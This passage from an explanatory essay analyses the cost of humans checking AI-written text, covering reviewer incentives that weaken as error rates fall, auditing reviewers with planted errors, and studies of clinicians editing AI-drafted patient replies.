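A company can try to correct the imbalance by paying reviewers for accuracy, but this becomes more expensive as the model improves. If a reviewer gets a bonus for every article that turns out to be correct, the first minute of checking raises the chance of the bonus by about *q*/κ. The bonus therefore has to equal at least κ/*q* minutes of pay to make that minute worthwhile. This is nearly 3 hours' pay per article at an error rate of 3%, and nearly 28 hours' pay at 0.3%. At the lower error rate, a reviewer who read nothing would still collect the bonus for almost every article.

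Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational manager might prefer a less reliable AI system because it keeps people alert.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes auditing reviewers so that their incentive depends on how often they are audited, not on how often the AI is wrong. A manager can do this by planting errors in, for example, 5% of the articles. A bonus of 100 minutes' pay for each planted error caught is then enough to make the first minute of checking worthwhile for the reviewer. The bonuses cost at most 5 minutes' pay per article on average, however good the model becomes.

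### When the team doesn't need to check

The producing team can spend 12 minutes checking an article once, while 1,000 customers who each checked it for one minute would spend almost 17 hours. The calculation supports having the team check first when many people will use the same text, but it doesn't support checking everything.

If an error wastes 2 minutes of each reader's time, an article with a 3% error rate needs at least 89 readers before the first minute of checking saves as much time as it takes. With five readers or fewer, the error wastes no more time than the repair takes, so even a known error isn't worth fixing. But an error that destroys a day's work justifies checking even if the article has only one reader. A chatbot's answer usually has a single reader, so whether to check it depends on how much harm an error could do. A person should check an answer about deleting an account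 before the customer sees it, but probably doesn't need to check one about changing the colour of a menu.

Some readers can also find errors faster than the team. Suppose a missed error wastes 600 minutes of each reader's time, and the readers are specialists who take 1 minute on average to find an error that takes the team 5. It takes less time in total for each reader to check the draft if there are up to four of them, and for the team to check it if there are five or more.

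Readers should have agreed to receive work that has had less checking. Some of Choudhuri and colleagues' respondents accepted rough work if the sender clearly described it as a draft and explained its purpose. Others objected when colleagues sent text they hadn't read themselves and labeled it "please verify". One respondent described this as "subcontracting the work to ME!"

### When a draft isn't worth correcting

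An AI draft saves time only if checking and correcting it takes less time than writing from scratch. In July 2026, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reported that physicians may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies than writing their own.

The study behind this report, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), used an LLM judge to compare AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. It didn't measure review time. It estimated that drafts from the best models would reduce clinicians' edits by 25% to 26%, and that a reply written by another clinician would reduce them by only 24%. Much of the editing would therefore reflect personal judgement, not mistakes by the model.

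Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, told Dartmouth that a doctor who has to edit 75% of a message may lose time. He guessed that drafts would bring a substantial benefit only if that share fell below 30%. By that standard, even the best models in the study are close to the point where a draft is no help. But his colleagues say drafts already save them about 25% of their time on shorter messages.

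Measured reply times differ little with or without an AI draft. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, recorded how long 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital took to answer 919 messages in 2024. The median was 157 seconds when they wrote from scratch, 153 when they kept a meaningful part of the draft, and 171 when they discarded nearly all of it. These differences were not statistically significant. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages in each group may have differed in difficulty. A typical reply was only a few dozen words long, and reading a draft that short can take as much time as using it saves.

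AI drafts help more with longer texts. In *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials* (2026), clinicians needed 5.1 minutes to review an AI-written leaflet and 18.5 minutes to rewrite a leaflet themselves. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* (2025) combined 17 studies that included editing time and found that AI tools reduced the time clinicians spent on documentation, though the reduction varied widely.

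These results fit a rule from Ahuja's *The Checking Problem* (2026). AI is worth using even if people review everything, as long as checking takes much less work than producing the text, but not if checking takes nearly as much work as making the decision yourself. In Ahuja's tests on financial documents, reviewers had no basis for skipping any answers that came without confidence scores. When the model had to include sources and confidence scores, the share needing review fell to 49%, and the errors left after review stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 cases. For the help articles, these scores could direct reviewers to a doubtful time limit but not to a missing warning, because only text the model wrote can be scored.
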